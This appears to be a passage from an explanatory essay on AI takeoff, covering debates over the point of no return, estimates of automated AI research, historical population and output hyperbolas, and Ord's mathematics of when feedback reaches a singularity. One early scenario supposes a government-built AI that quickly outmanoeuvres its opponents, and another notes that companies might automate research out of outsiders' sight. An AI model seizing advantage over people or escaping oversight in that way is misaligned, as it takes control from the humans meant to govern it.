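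Kokotajlo also argued that the four-year test can mislead in both directions. In one of his scenarios, weaker AI is already profitable and everyone is alarmed about it, but deployment takes years, and growth eventually goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. Output fails the test although people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government gathers the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output passes the test long after the point of no return.

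Kokotajlo called these arguments inconclusive and said the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates, though he later wrote that it would probably come before the acceleration. In conversation, Christiano told him that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than older technologies, so firms could deploy each generation in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful, but it did not change his mind.

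### Copied researchers

On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues published the most detailed recent case for a fast loop. It does not assume a jump or secrecy. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The argument focuses on software because better software can be used in research almost at once, while better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. An AI that does research is also software, so a company can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by dividing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a developer's computers can generate in a day by the number an AI generates to do a researcher's day of work. OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and on a set of AI research tasks,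 models used about 500,000 tokens for work of up to eight hours. That gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's AI. It also measures a researcher's day of work by the length of the AI's output, which is little evidence of how many of those millions could work usefully at once. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide it.

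More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. If research were fully automated, efficiency gains at the present rate would enlarge this workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

To see how fast progress could accelerate, they start from a recent estimate that software improvements halve the computing power needed to train an AI of given ability about every 4.5 months. Published estimates of the returns to research imply, on average, that each further doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings would then take

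4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate gain from replacing thousands of researchers with millions. It also leaves out limits on computing power and data, which would slow things down. Its assumption that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before implies that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months, only two months after Chan and colleagues stop counting. They say that such models break down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. The 17-month figure is better read as a sign of how quickly the feedback could build than as a date.

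Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a news report for Axios, stressed that they consider an explosion far from certain. They name four things that could prevent or slow it, and rate the evidence on each:

- Diminishing returns to research probably would not prevent an explosion, but this finding relies on limited data and simplified models.
- The evidence on whether experiments would run short of computing power is mixed, and the supply of suitable data varies a great deal between fields.
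- Indirect evidence suggests that fast enough automation could overcome the tasks that are hardest to automate, but nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.
- There is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold research back. A single training run can take three months or more.

Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

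Their calculation leaves the question of order open, because the 17 months begin when AI can do all AI research and it doesn't estimate how much output has risen by then. Christiano could accept every number in it and reply that AI able to do all of that work would already have been transforming other industries for years. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, and if they are right, the loop could run while most firms were still adopting older systems. AI companies also use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders might not know that research had been automated.

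Yudkowsky assumed that regulation would hold back output but not research. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider limits on how far AI capabilities may rise within a given period, which would slow research too. If governments limited research strictly but regulated existing AI lightly, a productivity surge would have more time to arrive before an intelligence explosion.

### A bet on the doubling test

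Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, later offered to bet at odds of 2:1 that the central predictions in Christiano's essay would prove false, and he proposed the four-year test to settle it. He admitted he was mildly surprised by how smooth AI progress had been so far. But he argued that people who predicted a fast takeoff had always expected it to begin when AI became good enough to do AI research, and that AI was growing in scale much faster than in economic value. He expected automated research to widen that gap.

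Another participant replied that AI was already doing AI research, citing chip design, code and synthetic training data. Habryka agreed that a little of this was happening, but thought that people overstated the chip work and that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of research. The other participant also saw no reason for a sudden change between AI doing 99.99% of his work and AI doing all of it. Habryka answered that this was a matter of degree, and said he would be somewhat surprised if the world economy doubled even once before growth became much faster.

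If Habryka meant to risk two dollars to win one, the bet makes sense only if he thinks the chance of output failing the four-year test is above two-thirds. Christiano had meanwhile moved towards him, raising his own probability of failure from 30% to 40–50% in the discussion of the two-part economy. Almost all of that probability was for cases where output would only narrowly fail. He had also become more confident that capability would not jump, and put the chance of a sudden leap at under 10%.

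## The case for a mathematical singularity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* on the Slovenian news site 24ur. The forecast was partly a joke; Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But the curve behind it fitted past population well, and people now apply the same kind of equation to AI.

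### A hyperbola for world population

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for humans, because people can communicate and solve problems together. They let the growth rate rise with the size of the population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population over the past two thousand years. The best fit was

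N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population on the curve doubles each time half the remaining years have gone by. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average, and the margin of error on the final date was five and a half years either way.

The table compares this curve with the population figures in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993). Growth rates are yearly averages over the following decade.

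| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |

These figures explain why writers disagree about when the curve failed. Alexander (2019) says in *1960* that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives a date around 1993. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. By the 1970s it had fallen below the curve's rate. But population had started out above the curve, so the total took another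 two decades to fall below it. Someone tracking only the total would therefore have seen no failure until about thirty years after growth stopped accelerating.

The curve failed because births stopped rising with output. For most of history, more food meant more surviving children. As people became richer, they had fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition, and the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Alexander adds that growth could never have followed the curve to the end, because there is a limit to how quickly people can have children.

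The curve's fit to the distant past is less clear. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the news agency APA that it matches the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. That period is much shorter than two thousand years. Alexander, looking at a graph of world output, thinks an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome could have extrapolated to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. The economist Javier Birchenall disagrees, at least about population. In an essay that Nautilus reports, he says that someone extrapolating Neolithic trends in 200 BC would have expected today's population by the year 1000. If he is right, extrapolating the trend at different times would not always have given the same date.

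### People, ideas and output

Von Foerster's group had no economic theory to explain their curve. Kremer supplied one, based on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever technology raises incomes above subsistence, population grows until incomes fall back. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves. Since population grows in step with technology, its growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the equation of a hyperbola.

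Kremer tested this on population estimates that start at 125,000 people in one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If that relation had held from 1960, when there were 3.02 billion people, population would have become infinite after 1 / (0.00524 × 3.02) ≈ 63 years, in about 2023. This is close to von Foerster's date, though the two fits cover much of the same history.

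Kremer also compared five regions that had long been cut off from one another, which gave him evidence that did not depend on the shape of a curve. The regions' technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC. A perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times, which is suggestive, but five regions is a small sample.

He did not predict an infinite population, and he took von Foerster's date to be a joke. In his full model, the feedback that produces the hyperbola also ends it. Technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children.

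David Roodman fitted a similar model to world output in 2020, using data back to 10,000 BC and adding random shocks so that it gives a range of possible dates. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that the fitted trend reaches infinity by 2047. The model's median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2034 and 2065.

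Roodman's model fits badly around the Industrial Revolution, when growth was faster than it predicts, and since 1960, when growth has been slower. Davidson explains the recent slowdown by the demographic transition, which he dates to about 1880 in the richest countries. The model's central assumption, that extra output produces extra people, then stopped holding, so he does not think the trend can simply be extrapolated. For the past 150 years, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year.

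### How far to trust the ancient numbers

These fits all depend on guesses about people who left no records. Kremer's figures for the years before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology. Most of his numbers up to 1900 come from a single source, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history.

Estimates of long-run world output also rely on McEvedy and Jones's book. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two attempts to estimate long-run world output with something close to the best methods. DeLong's estimate takes its population figures from Kremer, and Angus Maddison's draws heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500.

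DeLong also had to estimate incomes for periods with no income data. According to Hanson (2000), DeLong took a relation between income and population growth that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950 and applied it to earlier times. His ancient output figures are therefore derived largely from his population figures. If both follow a hyperbola, the output curve adds little evidence beyond the population curve. DeLong cautioned, in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, that agreement between population estimates does not make them correct.

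Kremer had some good replies. If historians underestimate the population at one date, growth after that date looks too fast. This makes small populations appear to grow quickly, which works against his theory. McEvedy and Jones also seemed to think that population rose in steps after great inventions, so they were unlikely to have adjusted their numbers to fit a smooth hyperbola. Kremer's result was almost the same when he used only the figures after 200 BC.

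These replies support the claim that growth sped up, but they do not settle whether it did so smoothly. Davidson notes that most research on very long-run growth describes a single change of pace around the Industrial Revolution, and he finds the ancient data too uncertain to decide between that account and smooth acceleration. He thinks feedback between people and ideas probably contributed to the acceleration but does not fully explain it.

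For AI, the feedback from output to research matters more than the exact shape of the historical growth curve. Alexander argues that the world lost its way of turning money into researchers. Extra output used to feed more people, some of whom had ideas. Industrial economies instead used it to build machines such as tractors, which don't produce ideas. AI that could do research would restore the link, because money would buy computers to run more AI researchers.

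### How an equation reaches infinity

Suppose a quantity A grows according to

dA/dt = cA^(1+e),

where c is a positive constant and e is an ordinary number, unrelated to the base of natural logarithms. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, cA^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If e is negative, growth slows as A rises. If e is positive, growth speeds up, and the equation leads to

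1/A^e = 1/A₀^e − ect,

where A₀ is the starting value. The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero after a finite time. At that moment A is infinite. The date is

T = 1 / (ecA₀^e).

The starting growth rate is g = cA₀^e, so the formula simplifies to T = 1/(eg). A quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year becomes infinite after 50 years when e is 1, 500 years when e is 0.1, and 5,000 years when e is 0.01. Von Foerster's curve has an e of about 1.

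Any positive e gives a singularity, however small it is, while exponential growth requires e to be exactly zero. Davidson found that many theories of economic growth likewise produce steady exponential growth only if some parameter takes one precise value, and usually nothing explains why it should. His preferred explanation of the past century is that the number of researchers has itself grown exponentially. That explanation implies slower economic growth as population growth slows, so exponential growth's dependence on a precise value is not by itself a reason to expect an explosion.

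### Automated research

To apply the equation to AI, let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. In Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the starting point is a standard equation for research, which Chan and colleagues also used:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when there is more labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

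When people do the research, E depends on the number of researchers. If that number grows at a steady n% a year, software quality settles into exponential growth of λn/β% a year. Better software does not increase the number of researchers.

Under full automation, it does. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour is computing power times A. Writing k for computing power, and holding it fixed, gives

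dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the earlier equation with e = λ − β. It has a singularity if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, the returns to research, is above 1.

Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues, so e is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. Doubling software quality doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40 ≈ 2.64. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01 ≈ 2.01. The net effect is a 31% rise in the growth rate, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. How accurately r can be measured is a separate question.

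The only other number the formula needs is the starting growth rate. Li and colleagues set it at a rate that would double software quality every 4.5 months if it stayed constant, which is 15.4% a month, compounded continuously. The singularity then comes after

1 / (0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months.

Because growth accelerates from the first day, the first doubling takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5. Later doublings go as follows.

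| Doublings completed | Software quality, starting from 1 | Length of the latest doubling | Time left until the singularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 months | 12.7 months |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 months | 9.7 months |
| 3 | 8 | 2.3 months | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 32 | 1.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 11 days | 34 days |
| 20 | about a million | 17 hours | 2.3 days |
| 30 | about a billion | 1.1 hours | 3.7 hours |

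Chan and colleagues' calculation implied a singularity after 19 months because they took the 4.5-month doubling time to be the length of the first doubling. The other date differs because it rests on a different interpretation of the same doubling time.

The lower rows are hard to believe because a single training run can take three months, longer than the third doubling. Li and colleagues say their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

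The date is also very sensitive to e, which is the difference between two uncertain numbers of similar size. If λ were 1.26, only 10% lower, e would be 0.25 and the singularity would come after 26 months. If λ were 1.20, it would come after 34 months, and if λ were 1.00, there would be no singularity. A value of λ above 1 is surprising, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work.

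Li and colleagues contribute a version in which improvements arrive at random times, and more often as software gets better. Randomness doesn't change whether there is a singularity, but it makes the date uncertain. If each improvement doubles software quality, the singularity is 19 months away on average, with a 90% chance that it arrives in about 10 to 32 months. If each improvement adds only 5%, the standard deviation falls from 37% of the average wait to about 10%.

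These ranges assume that λ, β and the starting rate are known exactly. Even then, proportional uncertainty about the time left does not shrink as the singularity approaches. If e is uncertain and could be very close to zero, the average wait is infinite, although every positive value of e eventually leads to a singularity.

### Routes through capital and automation

An economy needs machines, buildings and materials as well as software, so even infinitely good software would not make world output infinite. Economists have looked for conditions under which output would become infinite.

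In a 2017 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished a true singularity from super-exponential growth in which output stays finite. Full automation of production is enough for super-exponential growth. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last because the number of workers is limited. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears, and twice as many machines produce twice as much. Suppose that reinvestment makes the stock of machines grow by 10% a year, ignoring wear and tear, and that human researchers improve technology by 2% a year. Each machine then produces 2% more every year, so there is more to reinvest. The stock grows by 20% a year after 35 years and by 40% after 70, and growth keeps accelerating without output ever becoming infinite.

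A singularity is possible if machines also do research. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, and more machines improve technology. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to x% more machines, and 1% more machines eventually leads to y% better technology. If x times y is greater than 1, each cycle produces a larger improvement than the last, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

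Growth can explode even if machines do only part of the work. In a simple version of the model, machines do a fraction m of the work in both production and research, x is 1/(1 − m), and y is m. Growth explodes if the product of x and y is greater than 1, which happens when machines do more than half of the work. If they do a third of the work, the product is 0.5, and if they do 60%, it is 1.5. But the model assumes that enough extra machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work. If machines can't replace humans in some essential tasks, growth may not explode even when machines do more than half of the work.

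Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that any number of factories can use the same design. An economy that doubles its factories and workers can double its output without any new designs. If it also doubles its level of technology, output more than doubles. Growth therefore tends to accelerate when output can be turned into more of every input, unless new ideas become harder to find too quickly. Before about 1880, extra output produced more machines, more people and more ideas. After that, it stopped producing more people. AI that could replace workers and researchers would make growth accelerate again in this model, because extra output could be used to produce more AI.

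Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. His case doesn't depend on output ever becoming infinite. He cites a survey in which every economic expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The experts saw data from the twentieth century and weren't asked about advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if AI could do research.

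Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, add a feedback loop through data. AI needs data to learn a task, and an economy produces that data whenever it carries out the task. More production means more data, which makes machines more productive at the tasks they already do and lets them take over others. In their model, data never wears out.

The speed of this process depends on whether the economy can accumulate capital. If the stock of machines is fixed, automation may be fast at first but eventually becomes very slow, because people keep some tasks for a long time while the machines that could do them are more useful elsewhere. If the economy can keep building machines, growth explodes in finite time. Farboodi and colleagues prove that this holds even when tasks depend strongly on one another, extra data quickly becomes less useful, and machines wear out fast.

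This goes further than an earlier result by the economist William Nordhaus, which required machines to be good substitutes for labour across the economy from the start. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines become good substitutes as data accumulates. The result assumes that, with enough data, machines can do any task as well as a person. Someone who thinks some work will always need a human would reject that assumption.

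### What the infinity means

The infinity usually marks the point where a model breaks down, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe people would fill the universe, and was using the equation to draw attention to population growth. Li and colleagues say the singularity is a property of the idealised equation. Alexander expects some other bottleneck to stop the process, though he thinks the world could become very strange first.

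Li and colleagues also prove that fairly mild changes to their model remove the singularity. Software quality stays finite at every date if the rate of improvement levels off as software gets better, for instance because of physical limits, or if there is any fixed delay before an improvement can speed up research.

A hyperbola can still describe real growth for a long time. World population followed one for roughly 350 years after 1600, growing more than fourfold. In the 1960s and 1970s the curve was more accurate than conventional projections, even though the date at which it reached infinity was nonsense. If software followed Li and colleagues' curve for only five doublings and then slowed down, it would still become 32 times as efficient in about a year.

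## The case that the rate of change stays finite

Some of the best-known writers on the singularity expect growth to stay finite. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that before the middle of this century technology would be growing so fast that the curve would look vertical. He wrote that growth would mathematically "still be finite but so extreme" that it would seem to rupture human history, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves with technology.

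A critic later objected that an exponential curve is smooth and has no special point. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil agreed about the curve and said infinity was irrelevant. He was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past.

The rate of change can stay finite and still become very high. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. By the end of the century, progress would be about a thousand times as fast as at the start.

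Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly described progress in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical when looking ahead and flat when looking back.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book, Kurzweil calculates that knowledge would become infinite at a finite date if it grew in proportion to any power of itself above 1. He rejected such equations because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. He also thought the record fitted a double exponential, a curve whose percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005. Those three doubling times are evidence that growth accelerated, but only weak evidence for a double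 exponential over other accelerating curves.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) also describes growth that speeds up sharply while its rate stays finite. Hanson divided the history of world output into eras of exponential growth, and found that each era raised output by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. In the current industrial era, output doubles about every 15 years.

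His projections for the next mode have varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a 1998 mailing-list post, he suggested that the mode would start within about fifty years and have a doubling time between one month and four years. In the 2000 paper he suggested that it would start within a century and have a doubling time of days, and said the data supported this only weakly.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* quotes another version, in which growth speeds up by a factor of 60 to 250, as it did in the last two transitions, and output doubles every week to every month. But dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. In the quoted version, output would start doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and could grow a millionfold in the two years after that. All these projections rely on just two earlier jumps.

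The essay also objects that if every jump is about the same size, the sequence of modes leads to a singularity even though growth within each mode is exponential. Suppose each mode lasts eight doublings and grows a hundred times faster than the last. A mode with a 15-year doubling time then lasts 120 years. The next lasts about 14 months, the one after that about four days, and infinitely many later modes fit into the following hour or so. Hanson's history therefore implies finite growth only if the modes run out or the jumps get smaller.

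The essay suggests that the jumps shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15. The next doubling time would then be about a year, close to computing's. The essay calls this a shot in the dark.

Hanson also approached the subject through the supply of investment in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He defines a singularity as an economy in which consumption per person grows far faster than the 3% or so a year at which people discount the future, so 50% growth would easily qualify. Extrapolating the share of capital that people reinvest, he thought the economy might get there in about a century and a half, three times as long as he had allowed in his post of the same year. He thought people who expected output to double as fast as computing power were overlooking the slower physical processes that would hold it back.

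### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Kurzweil's double exponential belongs to a class of curves that economic models usually leave out. In the standard equation for a quantity A, growth reaches infinity whenever its percentage rate keeps rising. Ord gives an equation in which it does not:

dA/dt = kA log A,

where k is a positive constant, log is the natural logarithm and A starts above 1. Write L for log A. The percentage growth rate of A is the rate at which L rises, so

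dL/dt = kL.

This means L grows exponentially. An exponential is finite at every date, so L is always finite, and so is A.

Suppose A starts at 2 and L doubles every year. A reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and about 4.3 billion after five. After ten years A has 309 digits but is still finite.

A slightly faster growth law would produce a singularity. If growth is proportional to A(log A)² instead, the equation for L becomes dL/dt = kL². L then follows a hyperbola, and both L and A become infinite at a finite date. Ord's general test adds up the time A needs for each small gain as it grows to infinity. If the total is finite, there is a singularity.

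An equation of this kind could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A. Kurzweil had already justified the same form using the internet, whose value to each user he thought rises with the logarithm of the number of users. Ord considers the AI research case plausible but fragile, because ideas might get harder to find or researchers might duplicate each other's work, and either could push growth into a different class. He would consider it a minor point if it were the only way for growth to accelerate without a singularity.

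### Rounds of improvement

His main argument is that AI improves in steps, with each system helping to build the next. The generation time is the length of one step. An equation with continuous feedback has no generation time, because it assumes that every gain speeds up research immediately.

Suppose each round takes a month. A can rise by any finite amount in a round, but only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so A is finite at every date. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never take less than some minimum time.

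If rounds can become arbitrarily short, a singularity is possible. Write Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the amount that A rises in that round. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. If the rounds shorten too slowly, even enormous gains per round cannot produce a singularity.

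Whether growth reaches a singularity may have little to do with how fast progress is, as one of Ord's examples, with numbers added, illustrates. The first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by 2 to the power of its current value. It goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four rounds, which take just over two years, it has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the lengths of the rounds add up to an infinite time.

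In the other example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which shrinks very slightly faster, and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity after about a hundred years, but A has gained only about 461 one year before it and less than 2,200 one second before it. Only this second process becomes infinite, although nearly everyone would consider the first more explosive.

Doubling times are not enough to settle the question, because they depend on both the length of a round and the gain it brings. If every round takes a month, and the first doubles A, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by 16, and so on, the doubling time halves every month. The doubling time falls towards zero, but A stays finite because each round still takes a month.

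Foresight Institute's essay claims that positive feedback produces exponentials and never singularities, and that even if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235, the explosion would follow an exponential. The general claim is wrong, since feedback can produce a singularity when the time per round shrinks fast enough. But Ord's theorem explains the uranium example, because a neutron takes a short time to cause the next fission, and that time does not shrink towards zero as the reaction grows.

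### Ever-faster computers

Ray Solomonoff's model of AI researchers who repeatedly double the speed of their own computers meets both of Ord's conditions. The rounds of doubling take four years in total, and speed grows without limit.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity doesn't require speed to double each time. If the tenth generation of computers is ten times as fast as the first and the hundredth is a hundred times as fast, the researchers need 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … times as long as the first round took. That sum is infinite, so there is no singularity. If speed rises with the square of the generation number, they need 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times as long. With a first round of two years, the singularity would arrive in a little under 3.3 years. Moravec then located the very fine line between these two cases, which is the same line that separates A log A from equations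 that reach infinity.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a scenario in which each AI system makes training its successor slightly quicker. Ord notes that they don't suggest this could go on forever.

Both models work mathematically because nothing in them takes a fixed amount of time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Some of the loops through which AI could improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips. Redesigning the training process takes months. Rewriting the software that gives a model tools and instructions may take seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved.

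### What a minimum time does to the curve

If the generation time reaches a floor, what follows depends on how much each round adds. If every round adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. If every round adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord finds the second case quite plausible, and sketches an intelligence explosion in four phases, which he numbers from zero:

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
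| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential, at human speed |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | Rounds reach their minimum length | Exponential, at machine speed |
| 3 | AI approaches the limits of what is possible | Slowing towards a plateau |

A hyperbola could fit much of phase 1 but stop fitting in phase 2, long before AI came near any limit on its abilities. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

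In the example from Li and colleagues, software quality A becomes infinite after 16.7 months. If the doubling time can't fall below one month, growth follows the original curve until about month 13, when A is 47 times its starting value. From then on, A doubles once a month. At 16.7 months, A is roughly 600 times its starting value, and a month later it is about 1,200 times.

The table gives the result for other minimum doubling times.

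| Shortest possible doubling time | When growth reaches it | A after 16.7 months, starting from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | month 5.6 | about 37 |
| 1 month | month 13.0 | about 600 |
| 1 week | month 15.8 | about 27,000 |
| 1 day | month 16.5 | about 4 million |

Halving the minimum makes A about six times as large on that date. So even if we know that growth stays finite, we can say little about how far it will go unless we also know the minimum.

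The table also relies on each round adding at most a fixed proportion to A. A minimum generation time of one month implies a minimum doubling time of one month only if no round more than doubles A. If each monthly round squared A instead, three rounds would take it from 47 to about 24 trillion, which is still finite but far larger than 600.

A delay before new software comes into use has much the same effect as a minimum generation time. Li and colleagues changed their equation so that the size of the AI workforce depends on software from some months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current software. With a three-month delay, the workforce during the first three months depends only on software that existed before the start, so progress is finite. During the next three months, it depends on software from the first three, so progress is finite again. The same reasoning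 applies to every later period, so the model has no singularity, however strong the feedback.

With a three-month delay and constant software quality before the start, A is only about ten times its starting value after 16.7 months. Growth still accelerates. Li and colleagues calculate that in the long run the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, so A grows as a double exponential. Their proof applies when all the feedback passes through the delay. If some improvements took effect immediately, the result might not hold. For example, a company might need three months to train a new model but be able to make its existing models run faster overnight.

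### Ceilings on the level itself

The models so far don't limit how good AI can become. In reality there are probably several limits, and Ord separates limits on any mind from limits on a particular technology. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, even the best possible neural network may use a given chip far less well than it could be used, and some skills may lack training data. An explosion could therefore stop well below the greatest intelligence possible in principle.

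Resources are finite too. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Expansion beyond it would be slow and at most cubic, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the distance travelled. Exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth, so resources could not keep growing exponentially for ever.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to turn limits of this kind into tests that a data centre's operator could apply. They treat electrical power, cooling, memory and data transfer rates between machines as caps on how fast AI can improve, and chip factories and construction schedules as caps on the supply of computing power. To determine whether these caps are enough to rule out a singularity, they use essentially the same test as Ord, checking whether the time needed for all the gains adds up to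 a finite total.

One proposed cap on growth is Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre drawing one gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second, however good its chips were. This rate is finite, but it is too large to give much idea of when growth would slow down.

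Limits on chips and power also do not stop software from improving, and the 16.7-month curve already holds computing power fixed. This improvement has a limit, because an AI researcher must perform some calculations. But nobody knows how few are needed, so knowing the supply of chips is not enough to predict how high the curve would go.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis argues against Kurzweil that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, is steepest halfway up and then levels off. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate is proportional to both the current size and the room left below the ceiling. Modis calculates that the curve clearly differs from an exponential once growth has reached about 13% of the ceiling. He concludes that a trend that still looks exponential but already seriously affects society will level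 off at between 7 and 14 times its present size.

His best example is oil. Cumulative production in the United States fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, then departed from it. He adds that Gordon Moore at first expected the number of transistors on a chip to double every year, but by 1975 had changed this to every two years. Moore's revision implies slower growth, whereas Kurzweil's figures show growth in computing power speeding up, though the two men measured different things.

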